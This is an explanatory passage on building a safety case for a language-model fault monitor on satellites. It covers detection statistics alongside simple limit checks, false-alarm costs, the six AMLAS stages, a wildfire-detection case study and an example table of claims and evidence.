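To show that the model alone misses fewer than 1% of such faults, operators would need to test it on 299 of them without a miss. With the simple check in place, they need to show only that the model misses at most 30%, which takes nine faults without a miss. Showing that the check is probably perfect requires different evidence, such as a formal proof and a review of its few lines of code. If operators have 95% confidence in each of the two figures, they can have 90% confidence in the product of the two, because the 5% chances of error add up.

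This bound applies only to faults that both channels should detect. The voltage check cannot help with a fault like that of XMM-Newton's thermostat, which stayed within its limits for two months. If simple checks of this quality cover 60% of all faults and the model misses 30% of the rest, the overall miss rate is

0.6 × 0.004 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Almost all of the missed faults are ones that only the language model could have caught. The simple checks protect against the dangers that engineers foresaw, but they cannot make up for a weak model when a danger was unforeseen.

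False alarms also add up, because either channel can raise one. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of each kind of error by the loss it causes. If the model raises 12 false alarms a year and each takes an operator half an hour to check, operators would spend six hours a year on them. If each one instead put the satellite into safe mode for a day, the satellite would lose 12 days of observations. It is therefore usually better to let the simple check act and have the language model only alert the operator. p_A then also has to include the faults that the model detects but the operator dismisses or sees too late.

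### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case brings such evidence together in an argument that reviewers can examine. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building one for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, puts the number of pieces of evidence it produces at 34. The method has six stages, which for a satellite monitor might work as follows:

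1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. AMLAS notes that redundancy from conventional parts, such as limit checks, may reduce the burden on it.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable targets, for example at most one false alarm a month, and stable verdicts when some readings are missing.
3. **Data.** They collect separate data for development, internal tests and final verification, and check that the labels are right.
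4. **Learning.** They record how they chose and adjusted the model. For an off-the-shelf language model, this would mostly concern the choice of model, prompt and worked examples.
5. **Verification.** Testers check each requirement on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the model on its final hardware, monitor whether their assumptions still hold in service and keep a log of its errors.

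A test can be no more accurate than the labels it treats as correct. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The same model's errors fell by 30% with the labels settled by discussion. Labels for satellite anomalies are also partly a matter of judgement.

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies all six stages to the wildfire detector. Eight small satellites would analyse their own images and send short alerts to the ground. Emergency services could miss a real fire or go to one that does not exist, so the team set a requirement for each hazard. The system must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellites' instruments capture, and it may send no more than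 52 false alerts a month, the average for an existing service. Satellite operators could likewise require a new monitor to raise no more false alarms than their limit checks already do.

Testing the 95% figure is realistic for wildfires, since it takes only 59 detections without a miss, and the United States averaged 69,000 wildfires a year in 2020 and 2021. A safety case for a satellite monitor would have to rely more on its architecture. For a language model beside existing limit checks, the main claims might be these:

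| Claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot silence a limit alarm | Review and tests of the program that passes on the alarms | The limits are right |
| The model raises at most one false alarm a month | Three months in shadow mode without one | The three months were typical |
| The model catches certain kinds of fault | Injected faults and replays | Real faults resemble the tested ones |
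| Operators still respond to limit alarms | Exercises with simulated faults | They respond the same way in service |

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, so it does not exactly fit a language model that follows a prompt. The method also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leaves the proof to a separate part of the safety case. Requirements for individual components can also be wrong, as they were for the A340's fuel and warning computers. The warning computer followed its rule when it disregarded the low-fuel alarm, so testing it against that rule would not have revealed the problem. Reviewers of a satellite monitor would also have to look for cases where every program works as specified and the alarm still reaches no one.
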